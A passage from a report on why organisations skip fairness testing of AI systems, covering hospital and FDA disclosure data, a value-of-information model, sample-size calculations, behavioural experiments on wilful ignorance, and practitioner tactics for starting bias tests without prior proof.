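- 32.6% did none of the three.

These figures set limits on the share of hospitals that checked accuracy but not bias. It must be at least the difference between the first two figures:

65.6% − 52.9% = 12.7%

It can't be more than the share that checked accuracy without doing all three:

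65.6% − 46.7% = 18.9%

So between 13% and 19% of these hospitals regularly checked accuracy but not bias. They already had patient data, correct answers and staff who could run a test. Sorting the results by sex or age would usually have added little to the cost, so a tight budget is a weak explanation for not checking bias. If a demand for prior proof is holding back fairness testing in hospitals, these are the hospitals where it is most likely to be doing so. But a hospital may also have too few patients from some groups to learn much, or nobody may have raised the question.

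A larger group, 32.6%, did none of the three regularly. Whatever keeps them from testing for bias also keeps them from testing for accuracy, and it is probably a shortage of staff and money. Independent hospitals fit this pattern. Only 41% of them tested most of their models for accuracy, so their low rate of bias testing is part of a wider lack of testing.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that tested most of their models for bias rose by 13 percentage points, but the share that tested any rose by only one. It seems that hospitals already doing some testing did more, while few others started. The evidence trap would produce this pattern, because only hospitals that have tested some of their models have results to show their leadership. A difference in staffing would also produce it. The two surveys did not cover exactly the same hospitals, so the figures can't show what any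 one hospital did.

Neither survey asked hospitals why they didn't test their models. The American Hospital Association (2026) asks hospitals without electronic health records to choose their reasons from a list that includes costs, staff cooperation and a lack of qualified personnel. A similar list of reasons for not testing models, with "leadership wanted evidence of a problem first" as one option, would give the first national estimate of how common the trap is.

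The 2024 figures also cover only predictive models, and hospitals' use of generative AI, which produces text such as visit notes, has since grown quickly. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI built into their electronic records. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that this share had risen to 61% by 2025, when 77% of hospitals used generative AI in some form. Among the hospitals in the 2024 survey that regularly did none of the three checks on their predictive models, 28% were already using generative AI.

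### What makers of medical devices publish

Counts of published results avoid the flattering answers that surveys can produce, since anyone can check whether a document contains a figure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies can sell them and publishes a list of those that use AI, most of which analyse medical images.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reviewed 691 devices that the agency cleared between 1995 and 2023. Only 31 (4.5%) came with demographic information about the people in the test data, and 60 (8.7%) came with some assessment of bias, usually by sex or age. Fewer than half came with a sample size, and the median among those was 300. A group that made up a twentieth of such a sample, like group B in the invented example, would contribute 15 cases, too few for a company to say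 much about how well the device worked for that group, even with the group labels.

Newer devices come with more demographic information. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices the agency authorised in 2024. Of their summaries, 43.5% reported the sex of the people in the data and 15.5% reported their race or ethnicity. Different researchers made the two counts, so the increase may partly reflect different definitions. More importantly, these figures describe who was in the data, not how well the device worked for them. A summary reporting that 12% of patients were Black would be counted even if nobody had looked at the error rate for those patients.

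A 2026 review of radiology software, *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, covered 545 studies that tested commercial products. Of these, 392 reported the number of patients by age, sex or race, but only 77 of the 392 also reported how well the product worked for those groups. The 77 studies covered 52 products. The most studied product, a program that reads chest X-rays, had 34 studies, 16 of which included results for at least one group.

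That leaves 315 studies whose researchers knew something about the make-up of their sample but published no results by group. Somebody had already collected at least some of the demographic data, so the cost of collecting it can't be the main reason the results are missing, although some groups may have been too small for a useful comparison.

Some researchers may also have compared the groups and left the results out. A missing result in a published study or an FDA summary looks the same whether nobody ran the test, the test found no difference, or the company preferred not to publish the result. The counts therefore overstate how often testing is absent, by an unknown amount. This hardly matters to buyers and patients, who can't see the results either way, but it matters a great deal for the evidence trap, because a company with an unpublished result has already paid for the test.

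The gap in published results is even wider in Japan. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* examined 20 approved products and found none with performance results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three had results by scanner manufacturer. One lung nodule program detected 65% of nodules on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners.

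## Why a company may decline to pay for a test: decision theory, statistics and experiments

The surveys and counts don't show why so many systems have no published fairness results. One possibility is that the test isn't worth its price to the company. Decision theory offers a way to check, because a test is worth buying only if its result could change what the company does.

The value of information is how much better off a decision-maker expects to be from learning a fact before deciding. Health economists use it to judge whether a new technology needs more research before a health system adopts it. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* explains that the value of perfect information is the most the health system should pay for further evidence, because it equals the expected cost of deciding wrongly without that information.

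### The value of a perfect test

Suppose a company suspects that its system works worse for one group. The value of a perfect test, meaning one that always gives the right answer, depends on three quantities:

- p, the probability that the disparity exists
- H, what the disparity would cost the decision-maker if nobody fixed it
- M, the cost of fixing it, which is less than H

Without a test, the company can leave the system alone, at an expected cost of pH, or fix it just in case, at a cost of M. It picks the cheaper option, so its expected cost is min(pH, M). With a perfect test, it pays for the fix only if the disparity exists, at an expected cost of pM. The difference is what the test is worth:

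value = min(pH, M) − pM

The company gains from testing if this is more than the price of the test, c.

Without a test, the company would leave the system alone when p is low and pay for the fix when p is high. When p is low, the test is worth p(H − M), because it may catch a disparity that would have gone unfixed. When p is high, the test is worth M(1 − p), because it may show that the fix is unnecessary. The test is worth the most at p = M/H, where leaving the system alone and fixing it have the same expected cost.

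In an invented case, a disparity would cost users $500,000, of which the company would end up bearing $200,000 through refunds and compensation. The fix costs $60,000 and the test $30,000. The company breaks even at two values of p:

p × ($200,000 − $60,000) = $30,000, so p ≈ 21%

(1 − p) × $60,000 = $30,000, so p = 50%

Below 21%, the test costs more than the company expects it to save. Above 50%, the company would do better to fix the system without testing it. If the decision-maker counted all $500,000 of the harm, testing would be worth its cost from about 7% to 50%. The upper limit would not change because it does not depend on H.

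The table shows the value of the test in this case, before subtracting its $30,000 price. The last column adds $50,000 of legal costs if the test documents a disparity.

| Probability of a disparity | Value to the company | Value counting all harm | Value to the company with legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7,000 | $22,000 | $4,500 |
| 10% | $14,000 | $44,000 | $9,000 |
| 20% | $28,000 | $48,000 | $18,000 |
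| 30% | $42,000 | $42,000 | $27,000 |
| 50% | $30,000 | $30,000 | $5,000 |
| 70% | $18,000 | $18,000 | −$17,000 |
| 100% | $0 | $0 | −$50,000 |

In this case, because of the risk of legal discovery, the test is worth at most $27,000 to the company, so the company would not pay $30,000 for it at any value of p. The same is true for any exposure above $40,000. At high values of p, the company would refuse even a free test, because it could fix the system without testing it and leave no record of a disparity. Legal protection for companies that test their own systems would reduce this exposure.

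The model assumes that a company can fix a disparity it has not measured. Sometimes it can, for instance by collecting more training data from an underrepresented group. But if engineers need the test results to know what to fix, the company's only alternative to testing is to leave the system alone. The test's value is then p(H − M) for any p, and without legal exposure the company in the invented case should test whenever p is above 21%.

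### When it is rational to ask for evidence

If the company thinks p is 10%, the test is worth $14,000 to it, and a manager who refuses to pay $30,000 is acting in the company's financial interest. The manager can also reasonably ask for evidence that would raise p. Suppose the company receives a complaint, and such complaints are three times as likely when a disparity exists. The odds of a disparity rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises p from 10% to 25%, and the test becomes worth buying.

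Results from similar systems can raise p much further. All five commercial speech recognisers in the study that Barocas and colleagues cite had higher error rates for Black speakers. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few cases, gives a chance of (5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 86%, that a sixth would do the same. With the costs in the invented case, a team building the sixth system should start on the fix, if it knows how, instead of arguing about whether to test.

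The model does not justify paying for a test only after someone has measured the disparity in the company's own system. By then p is 1 or close to it, and another test for whether the disparity exists is worth nothing. The team might still need a test to find the cause or check a repair, but a manager who followed this rule would have refused the original test at every level of suspicion, including those where it would have saved the company money.

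A company can also be right to decline a test that would benefit the company and its users taken together. If p is 15%, the test is worth $21,000 to the company, which avoids an expected loss of $9,000 by declining to pay $30,000 and leaving the system alone. Compared with leaving it alone, the test would save the company and its users together an expected $66,000, so they miss an expected gain of $36,000 after the test's $30,000 price. Better arguments to leadership won't solve this problem, because leadership has not made a mistake. The test would become worthwhile for the company if the company had to bear more of the harm or if someone else paid for the test.

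Economists have studied the same problem for physical products. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how much harm their products do. In the basic model, a firm is not liable for the harm and can't make the product safer. It decides only whether to learn the risk, whether to tell consumers about it if disclosure is voluntary, and what price to charge.

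Learning the risk is usually worth less to the firm than to society, because the firm can't capture all of what consumers gain from knowing it. If the amounts consumers would pay for the product are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the harm h is never large enough to eliminate all demand, the information is worth Var(h)/4 to the firm and Var(h)/2 to society, where Var(h) is the variance of the harm. With other patterns of demand, the information can be worth more to the firm than to society.

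Polinsky and Shavell also found that firms learn less about their products when they must disclose whatever they find, because testing is riskier when they can't withhold bad results. Consumers are only somewhat suspicious of a firm that discloses nothing, since they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never ran a test. Buyers of AI products face the same uncertainty when a company publishes no results by group. The difference between mandatory and voluntary disclosure disappears under strict liability, where firms pay for all the harm they cause however careful they were. In the invented case, full liability would raise the company's H to $500,000, and it would start testing at 7%, as its users would want.

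### How many people a test needs

The price of a test depends largely on how many people it has to cover. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80% power. They also commonly use a 5% significance level, which means that if two groups don't really differ, the test will still find a difference 5% of the time.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total sample size, n. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, it is:

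n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V₁/q + V₂/(1 − q)) / d²

Here d is the gap to detect, q is the share of the sample that comes from group 1, and V measures how much results vary within each group. For an error rate e, V is e(1 − e).

Suppose a system makes errors on 5% of cases from group A and 8% from group B. V is then 0.0475 for A and 0.0736 for B. With equal numbers from each group, the formula gives a total of 2,112 people, or about 1,060 per group.

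Few companies can recruit equal numbers so easily. If group B makes up 5% of users and the company doesn't know who belongs to it, the team has to take a random sample and ask. By the same formula, it would need about 13,300 users, some 660 of them from group B. That is fewer than the 1,060 people from group B in the balanced sample, because the random sample includes so many people from group A that A's error rate is known almost exactly. If each labelled case cost $10, the balanced sample would cost about $21,000 and the random one $133,000. A company without demographic data could pay six times as much for the same answer.

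Large gaps are far cheaper to find. In the example at the start of this report, with error rates of 4% and 20%, about 60 people per group would be enough, or about 1,000 users sampled at random. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample. The cost of testing is therefore a good excuse for a company not knowing about small disparities, but a poor one for not knowing about very large ones.

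The number of people a test needs also depends on the metric. Singh and colleagues calculated the sample sizes needed to detect differences between white and Black people in the performance of a model that predicts who earns over $50,000. The model correctly identified 79% of white high earners and 68% of Black high earners, a gap that would take 1,379 people to detect. Detecting a three-point gap in how often it recognised lower earners would take 6,540. The share of "low income" predictions that were correct differed by only 0.3 percentage points between the groups, and confirming that would take 846,671 people. A manager who asks for proof on every metric is asking for a test on a similar scale, which nobody would want to pay for.

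Even a properly sized test is less valuable because it is imperfect. If the $30,000 test in the invented case has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, the company gains from it only when p is between 29% and 32%, instead of between 21% and 50%. Counting all the harm, the range is 9% to 19%, and above 19% it is better to fix the system straight away. Some refusals that look like the evidence trap may therefore be sound, because the test is too weak for its price. Cheaper statistical methods could widen these ranges.

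### What a small pilot can show

A team that can't get $30,000 may offer to run a small pilot first. Suppose it tests 100 people from each group and the true error rates are again 5% and 8%. With so few people, chance alone often produces a gap of three or four points. To be statistically significant, the gap in the pilot has to be about 6.8 points, more than twice the real one, which happens about 14% of the time. Any pilot that reaches significance will therefore exaggerate the problem, and if leadership funds the full test because of it, that test is likely to find a smaller gap.

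If the pilot finds nothing significant, the team should hardly change its mind. Suppose it started with a 20% suspicion. A null result has an 86% chance of occurring if the disparity exists and a 95% chance if it doesn't:

(0.20 × 0.86) / (0.20 × 0.86 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.172 / 0.932 ≈ 18%

The pilot's null result lowers the suspicion from 20% to about 18%. A null result from the full test, with its 80% power, would have lowered it to 5%. A company that follows the rule "no significant result, no funds" treats both results as conclusive. Under such a rule, a team could be worse off for having run a pilot, since leadership could cite it when refusing the next request.

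The pilot isn't worth much to the company either. At a 20% suspicion, the company's cheapest option without a pilot is to leave the system alone, at an expected cost of $40,000. The pilot has a 7% chance of producing a significant result, which would raise the suspicion to 41% and justify the full test. Assuming the full test is perfect, the pilot lowers the expected cost to about $38,150. That makes it worth about $1,850, less than the $2,000 it would cost to test its 200 cases at $10 each. A manager therefore has good reason to turn the pilot down, and doing so is better than running it and treating a null result as reassurance.

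Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, list three possible explanations for a clean result: there is no disparity, the test looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to find anything. The printed result looks the same in each case. Their experiments used only synthetic data, but this point doesn't depend on the data.

An equivalence test avoids this confusion by reversing the burden of proof. The evaluators decide in advance how large a gap they would accept, then conclude that the system performs equally well for both groups only if the data rule out a larger one. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* (Watson, Malik and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many patients such a test needs for medical models. Its examples count two groups' rates as equivalent if one is between 0.80 and 1.25 times the other. Suppose a model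 detects 75% of cases of a condition that affects a quarter of patients. Showing equivalent detection rates with 80% power then requires about 900 patients if the groups are the same size, and 2,600 if the disadvantaged group makes up a tenth of patients. If only 1% of patients have the condition and the disadvantaged group makes up a quarter of patients, the test requires about 30,700.

They then applied the method to published studies of cancer models. One study had data on 1,981 non-white and 2,249 white patients, and its model predicted whether colorectal cancer would return. If the model detected recurrences equally well in both groups, this was more than enough data to show it. But there was essentially no power to show that the model missed recurrences equally often in both groups, even though every recurrence is either detected or missed. The model missed only about 35 in all, so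 the ratio between the groups' miss rates was very uncertain. A company could honestly describe the same dataset as ample or useless, depending on whether it reported detections or misses.

Watson and colleagues took their limits from a guideline on discrimination in US hiring, and they warn against using them without thought. A model that found 95 of every 100 cancers in one group and 76 in another would be exactly at the limit. They suggest that a margin of five cancers per 100 might be more acceptable, which would require a larger sample.

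### Groups too small for proof

Some groups are so small that no result could meet a demand for statistical significance. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how badly a system would have to treat a small group before the difference became significant. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, it would have to reject at least six members of a group of ten. If it rejects 90% overall, the smallest group that could show a significant difference has 35 members, and the system would have to reject all 35. They call group sizes below such a minimum the "no-power" zone, because a test can't detect even the most extreme discrimination there.

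Groups can reach this zone quickly when evaluators combine attributes such as race, sex and age. Even a respectable medical dataset can contain very few people from a minority. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* describes a set of 20,413 patients used to predict acute kidney injury. A standard calculation recommends at least 511 patients for building the prediction model. A random sample of that size would include about 370 white patients, 40 Black patients, 18 Hispanic patients and 13 Asian patients.

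Ignoring statistical significance and acting on any gap above a fixed size doesn't solve the problem. Ferrara and colleagues found that common measures of this kind flag gaps that could easily be due to chance and miss others that are statistically significant. A threshold of 20 percentage points treats a group of ten people the same as a group of 10,000. So a company has reason to distrust a large gap in a tiny group, but if it required strict proof before funding a study, it would never fund a larger one of that group. The groups with the least data would wait the longest for a larger study, whatever their actual error rates.

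### Choosing not to know

A company may refuse a test because of what it costs or what might follow from it, but people also turn down information that is free. In an experiment in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), each participant chose how to divide money with a stranger. One option gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, and the other gave each of them $5. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports that most people chose the fair division.

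In another version, participants still knew that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but not which one gave the stranger $5 and which gave $1. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Many didn't, and Dana and colleagues found significantly less generous behaviour. If people simply cared about fairness, nearly all would have clicked and then chosen as before. The researchers concluded that some of the apparent preference for fairness was an illusion, because people behaved selfishly once they had an excuse.

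Larson and Capra (2009) repeated the experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* and confirmed the result. They used double-blind conditions to address the possibility that participants were only trying to look good to the researchers, and a design that controlled for other explanations.

Later experiments suggest that the effect is common but not universal. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from studies of this kind, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Forty percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others, and this avoidance reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points. Because the other 60% did look, making the information cheap and easy to get may well persuade a majority of companies to test, though not all of them.

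A fairness test is similar. A manager who has no results by group can launch a product without having decided to harm anyone. If a test shows that the system fails group B, launching it unchanged becomes a choice the manager has to defend. Asking for more evidence before testing delays that choice and sounds more responsible than refusing to test.

### From the laboratory to the company

These experiments don't show that 40% of managers avoid fairness tests. Participants decide alone about a few dollars of their own and can get the information with a click, whereas a manager spends the company's money and may need $30,000 to get the information. The experiments offer a reason why people avoid information when cost can't explain it, but in a company cost is often a sufficient explanation. Participants also face few consequences for staying ignorant, because the stranger affected by their choice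 never sues or complains to a newspaper. A company that expects users to discover a problem anyway has a selfish reason to find it first.

Other differences could make companies behave worse. Marginal Revolution describes a version of the original experiment in which two people chose at the same time and the selfish division took effect only if both chose it. Either could have protected the third person, yet each was much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone. Companies spread decisions across more people. A product manager can leave fairness to the legal team, which can wait for a request from engineering, and no one person has to refuse to test. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people find it much easier to maintain a biased belief when all their peers share it. If everyone on a launch team believes the system is fine, nobody has to make an effort to avoid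 evidence that it isn't.

On the other hand, a company may employ people whose job is to report suspected problems. A manager who refuses a test has to explain the refusal to the team, whereas a participant in the laboratory can skip the button without explaining why. Having to explain might make it harder for the manager to stay ignorant, or it might only lead to more elaborate excuses.

The hospitals that regularly checked accuracy but not bias are the closest match to the free button in the earlier evidence. Some may have preferred not to know, but the survey can't separate that from more innocent explanations. A company could learn more about its own managers' reasons by having someone offer to run the test for free. A manager worried only about the price should accept, so one who still refuses either fears the consequences of a finding or would rather not know.

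If avoidance is part of the problem, a team's wording could make it worse. Vu, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, suggests that moralistic framing threatens people's self-image and encourages them to stay ignorant. She proposes making the ethical option the default, and says researchers still need to test the idea of avoiding a strong moral emphasis. A product team might present results by group as a normal part of quality testing instead of opening with an accusation that the product harms people. But a manager who sees fairness as one quality measure among many may also find it easier to cut.

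### The case for requiring evidence

Managers have good reason to want some evidence before they pay for a test. Almost any system could fail some group, and each team in Madaio and colleagues' workshops named many more groups than one evaluation could cover. If leadership paid to test every suspicion, the money would soon run out, perhaps before anyone tested for the most serious problems.

Some of that money might also do more good elsewhere. Suppose the company in the invented case has already measured one disparity and thinks there is a 25% chance of another. Spending $60,000 to fix the known one saves the company $200,000, a net gain of $140,000. Spending $30,000 to test for the other has an expected net gain of $5,000. A manager who can't afford both should fix the known problem first, which is also what the users it affects would want.

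False alarms are an even better reason to be selective. Suppose a company tests 40 groups and the system serves two of them worse. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, the company can expect to find 1.6 of the two real disparities and report 1.9 that don't exist, so more than half of its findings would be wrong. At $60,000 a fix, it would waste about $114,000. The company could use a stricter significance level to keep the chance of any false alarm across all 40 tests to about 5%, but it would then need about 2,200 people in each group instead of 1,060.

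Now suppose the company tests only the ten groups for which someone has a specific reason for concern, and that these include the two it serves badly. It can still expect to find 1.6 real disparities, with only 0.4 false alarms, so four-fifths of its expected findings are real. The testing also costs much less. Because the findings are more reliable, leadership is more likely to believe the next one.

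Acting on a false alarm can do harm as well as waste money. *Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* (2026) tried to make a model fairer to different age groups, but the data included too few people over 50 for any single split into training and test sets to support stable conclusions. When groups are this small, an attempt to remove bias may fit the model to random noise. Pfohl and colleagues showed that even a real gap between groups may not be unfair. An engineer who forces the error rates closer together could make the model worse for one group without helping the other.

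These are strong arguments for asking a team why it suspects a disparity, how large it might be and what the company would do about it, but they don't justify asking for the test's result in advance. The ten-group example works because the company accepts complaints, gaps in the training data or failures in similar products as grounds for concern. If it accepted only disparities it had already measured, it would test none of the 40 groups and find neither of the two real problems.

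How well screening works also depends on where the grounds for concern come from. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that policymakers who rely only on existing evidence will systematically neglect some problems, because researchers don't choose their topics at random and companies disclose selectively. A company's internal evidence is skewed too, because users who write fluent English and know where to complain produce more of it than users who give up on the product. If the ten groups with grounds for concern included only one of the two that the system serves badly, the company would expect to find 0.8 real disparities instead of 1.6, and it would have no sign that it had missed the other group. It could guard against this by keeping part of the testing budget for groups it knows very little about.

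## Attempts inside companies to start testing without prior proof

A company that reserves money for groups it knows little about doesn't need proof of a disparity before it tests. Most teams have no such reserve, so they look for other ways to begin. Some try to persuade colleagues, look for risks on paper, or attach fairness questions to work that already has a budget. Others make the test cheaper or get the company to require it. Controlled experiments are rare in this field, and the 2026 review by Deng and colleagues includes only two. The evidence for most of these methods is therefore that someone tried them and thought they helped.

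### Persuading people who see no problem

On many teams nobody asks for a test because nobody suspects a disparity. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, spent about 22 hours observing meetings at a technology organisation that already had training, templates and a governance team eager to help. One data scientist, asked about possible concerns, immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspected that news coverage of racist and sexist algorithms had led staff to assume that a system with no obvious link to race or gender was safe.

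Their remedy was to show people stories of harm caused by their own systems. A language model takes a description of the product, lists people it might affect, including unlikely ones, and writes short accounts of what could go wrong. Further steps make the stories more surprising, concrete and severe. In one invented story, a company's maintenance software learns that few people use the accessible lift and delays its repairs, until the lift breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it.

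The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners. They advertised for people to take part in a study about evaluating machine learning in general, so as not to attract only enthusiasts. In each of two tasks, participants listed possible harms from a project of their own, considering a different fairness goal each time. Everyone did the first task without stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned each participant either the elaborate stories or plain ones of similar length that the language model had written from a single prompt.

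| Average per participant | Plain stories: first task | Plain stories: second task | Elaborate stories: first task | Elaborate stories: second task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 7.5 | 8.3 | 5.4 | 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm | 1.23 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.38 |

In the second task, people who read the elaborate stories found about four and a half times as many new categories of harm. That ratio overstates the stories' effect, because this group had found fewer categories in the first task and so had more left to find. Over both tasks, its members covered an average of 2.19 categories, about 40% more than the other group's 1.54. The effect was still statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the first task. The extra time is harder to interpret, because people may spend longer on a task out of interest or confusion.

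The experiment didn't include a budget decision, so it can't show whether a longer list of harms leads to a funded test. Two months later, the researchers contacted 25 of the participants, and nine replied. The six who had read elaborate stories described changes to their work, such as recruiting more diverse people for data collection, while the three who had read plain ones reported little change. People who had changed their work may also have been more willing to reply.

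The stories may be most useful for raising suspicions specific enough to check. One participant, who worked on code generation, listed no harms at first and called a story "very implausible", but then conceded that a model could fit English too closely. A team could check that by giving the model the same coding tasks with comments in several languages. But a story chosen for its severity doesn't show how likely the harm is, so a manager who funds a test because of a dramatic story may be harder to persuade next time if the test finds nothing.

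Teams can avoid part of this problem by citing real failures at other companies. Some practitioners whom Wang and colleagues interviewed already used lists of such failures, and examples are now easier for developers to find. Nahar and colleagues describe two research tools, Farsight and BLIP, that show developers news reports about systems related to their own. Public databases of AI incidents serve a similar purpose. These reports can show that a type of harm happens, but not how often, because people don't file reports about systems that worked. Support for using them comes from practitioners' experience, and no experiment has compared budget requests with and without such a list.

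### Finding risks on paper

A team can also find grounds for concern by examining how a system and the people around it make decisions. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, adapt a method that safety engineers use to identify dangerous conditions before an accident. It has four steps:

1. Draw the whole process, including the people, software and decisions involved.
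2. Go through it step by step and ask how each part could treat someone unfairly.
3. Rate each hazard's impact, from none to critical, and its likelihood, from rare to systemic. A moderate harm that is likely to happen, for example, counts as a medium-high risk.
4. Propose a change to the process that would prevent or reduce each hazard.

Broccia and colleagues tried this on recruitment at a manufacturer with about 2,000 employees and at a university school with about 150. Human resources staff described how they hired people, and two analysts independently reviewed each process before comparing their findings. They identified 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the school. Both organisations used AI to help write job advertisements, which could reproduce stereotypes. The school also used it to write interview questions, so a candidate who prepared with the same language model might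 have an advantage.

None of this required a measured disparity, and some of the hazards could be tested cheaply. The analysts thought that a CV's format or the order of applications might sway reviewers at the manufacturer. The company could check by giving reviewers the same CVs in different formats and orders. Other hazards may cost less to address than to test. A scoring guide for interviews could be worth introducing even if nobody knows whether the current interviews are unfair.

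The method's results depend heavily on who carries it out. Only 13 of the 29 hazards appeared on both analysts' lists before they compared notes, so a company that used one analyst might miss several, though some of those that only one analyst found may not be real problems. Three human resources managers reviewed the findings and considered most of them realistic, but one rejected the claim that nobody at the school oversaw hiring, because that manager oversaw it for professorships. At the manufacturer, the director called the hazard from CV formats "super realistic" but didn't want to impose a standard application form because it would make a personal process feel policed.

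Broccia and colleagues did not measure whether either process had treated any candidate unfairly. They also did not check the reliability of the risk ratings, and they proposed a remedy for every hazard regardless of its rating. The study is therefore of little help to a manager who can address only three of 15 hazards. But it gives a team specific reasons for concern, which may be enough if leadership accepts a reasoned suspicion as evidence.

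User reports are another cheap source of evidence, because companies already pay staff to handle complaints. In several newer studies covered by the 2026 review, practitioners kept internal databases of user-reported incidents or worked with customer service staff to include the reports in formal audits. These records let a team show a pattern instead of a single complaint. Because complaints come late and only from some users, some companies also ask users to test a product or deliberately try to make it fail. The review found that this usually happens late in development, after the team has settled the core features.

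### Using a budget that already exists

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners from 17 companies. Some had stopped asking for a separate fairness budget and instead added fairness work to procedures their companies already required. The researchers call this "piggybacking".

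One data scientist wrote a checklist to help product teams consider whether their AI features might be racially biased, but the company rejected it several times. Every product team already had to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before a launch, so the data scientist's colleagues persuaded the privacy team to add fairness questions to it. They no longer had to convince anyone to fill in a new form, and people from other teams began to get in touch about working on fairness.

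A product manager at another company made use of engineers' liking for numbers by having the team score each model from 1 to 10. A model with no analysis of fairness or explainability got a low score. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores", the manager said. This reverses the burden of proof in the evidence trap, because a lack of results by group counts against the model.

The practitioners who used these tactics worried about what they were giving up. The data scientist doubted the arrangement with the privacy team would last and wanted leadership to give fairness its own resources. Others thought a score left out much of what makes a system unfair, even though it helped them talk to engineers. Fairness and privacy are also in tension, because privacy assessments usually encourage teams to collect less personal data. A team that attaches fairness to privacy may get its questions asked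 but find it no easier to collect the demographic data needed to answer them.

Piggybacking can also hide how much effort the work takes. Participants wrote guides and ran workshops, sometimes in their spare time, and most of their companies didn't count this work in annual performance reviews. A manager who sees fairness work getting done without a budget may conclude that it doesn't need one.

Other practitioners favour building on existing procedures. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Ten said that successful governance depended on fitting into procedures the organisation already had, while six mentioned support from leadership. But neither study counted how many fairness tests resulted, and a team can answer a question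 on a privacy form without testing anything.

### Making the test cheaper

A lower price can make a test worth buying even when suspicion is weak. Partial pooling, a standard statistical method, reduces the number of people needed from a small group by combining its results with those of other groups:

estimate = w × (the group's own error rate) + (1 − w) × (the average across groups)

w = τ² / (τ² + V/n)

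As in the earlier sample-size formula, n is the number of people tested from the group and V measures how much results vary within it. The standard deviation of true error rates between groups is τ. As n grows, w approaches 1 and the group's own results count for more.

Suppose a company tests 50 people from a small group and the system gets six of them wrong, an error rate of 12%. The average across groups is 5% and τ is three percentage points. Taking V from the average error rate gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so w is about 0.49 and the estimate is:

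(0.49 × 12%) + (0.51 × 5%) ≈ 8.4%

Pooling lowers the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, from 3.1 to 2.1 percentage points. Without pooling, the company would need to test about 103 people from the group to get the same precision, about 53 more than with pooling.

The pooled result can also be more useful to a manager than "not significant", which is the only finding many small pilots produce. The true error rate probably lies between about 4% and 13%, with a slightly better than even chance that it is above 8%. The manager can use that probability to decide whether a larger test is worth paying for.

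Pooling assumes that, before seeing the results, the evaluator has no particular reason to expect this group to differ from the rest. If the system fails one group far more often than any other, pooling will understate the problem. For a group with ten errors in 50 cases, the same formula would reduce the estimated error rate from the observed 20% to 12.3%. A team should therefore report the unpooled figure as well. Pooling also requires results from several groups to estimate τ, so it can't help a company that has no demographic data.

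Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, try to reduce the cost of computing instead. Once someone has shown a disparity, their method addresses whether the company could have built a fairer model that performed as well. This matters in US disparate impact cases, where a neutral practice disproportionately disadvantages a protected group. If an employer shows that its hiring software serves a business need, the person suing must show that a less discriminatory alternative was available. Most people could not afford to train a rival to a large commercial model.

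For models of a given size, there is a lowest prediction error, or loss, that a developer can achieve at each level of disparity. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for an upper limit on that loss, which has this general form:

loss = B(N, D) + g(Δ)

N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data and Δ is the gap between the groups' average predictions. Because B doesn't depend on Δ, a larger model moves the whole curve down without changing its shape. An auditor can learn the shape from small models and then calculate where the curve should lie for the large one. If the company's model is well above the curve, the company should have been able to train a fairer model with the same performance. The full formula has seven unknown constants, so an auditor could in principle fit it with as few as seven small models. The auditor also needs test data, a small sample of the training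 data, and estimates of the size of the large model and its training set.

The derivation relies on strong assumptions. Group membership must be unrelated to the other information the model uses, and it must shift the odds of the outcome by the same factor for everyone. The best models must also fit their data about equally well at every level of disparity. When Cen and colleagues dropped the first assumption in 10,000 artificial cases, the formula still predicted the curves fairly well. But they used 300 training runs to trace a curve, many more than the minimum of seven, and found that several sets of constants fitted the same points. Two sets that give the same predictions for small models could give different predictions for a large one. Cen and colleagues also varied only the size of the models, not the amount of data.

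This method can't help a team justify its first test, because it starts from a disparity that someone has already measured. It could help later, if leadership refuses to fix the disparity because doing so would make the product worse. The team could then estimate the loss in performance before paying to retrain a large model.

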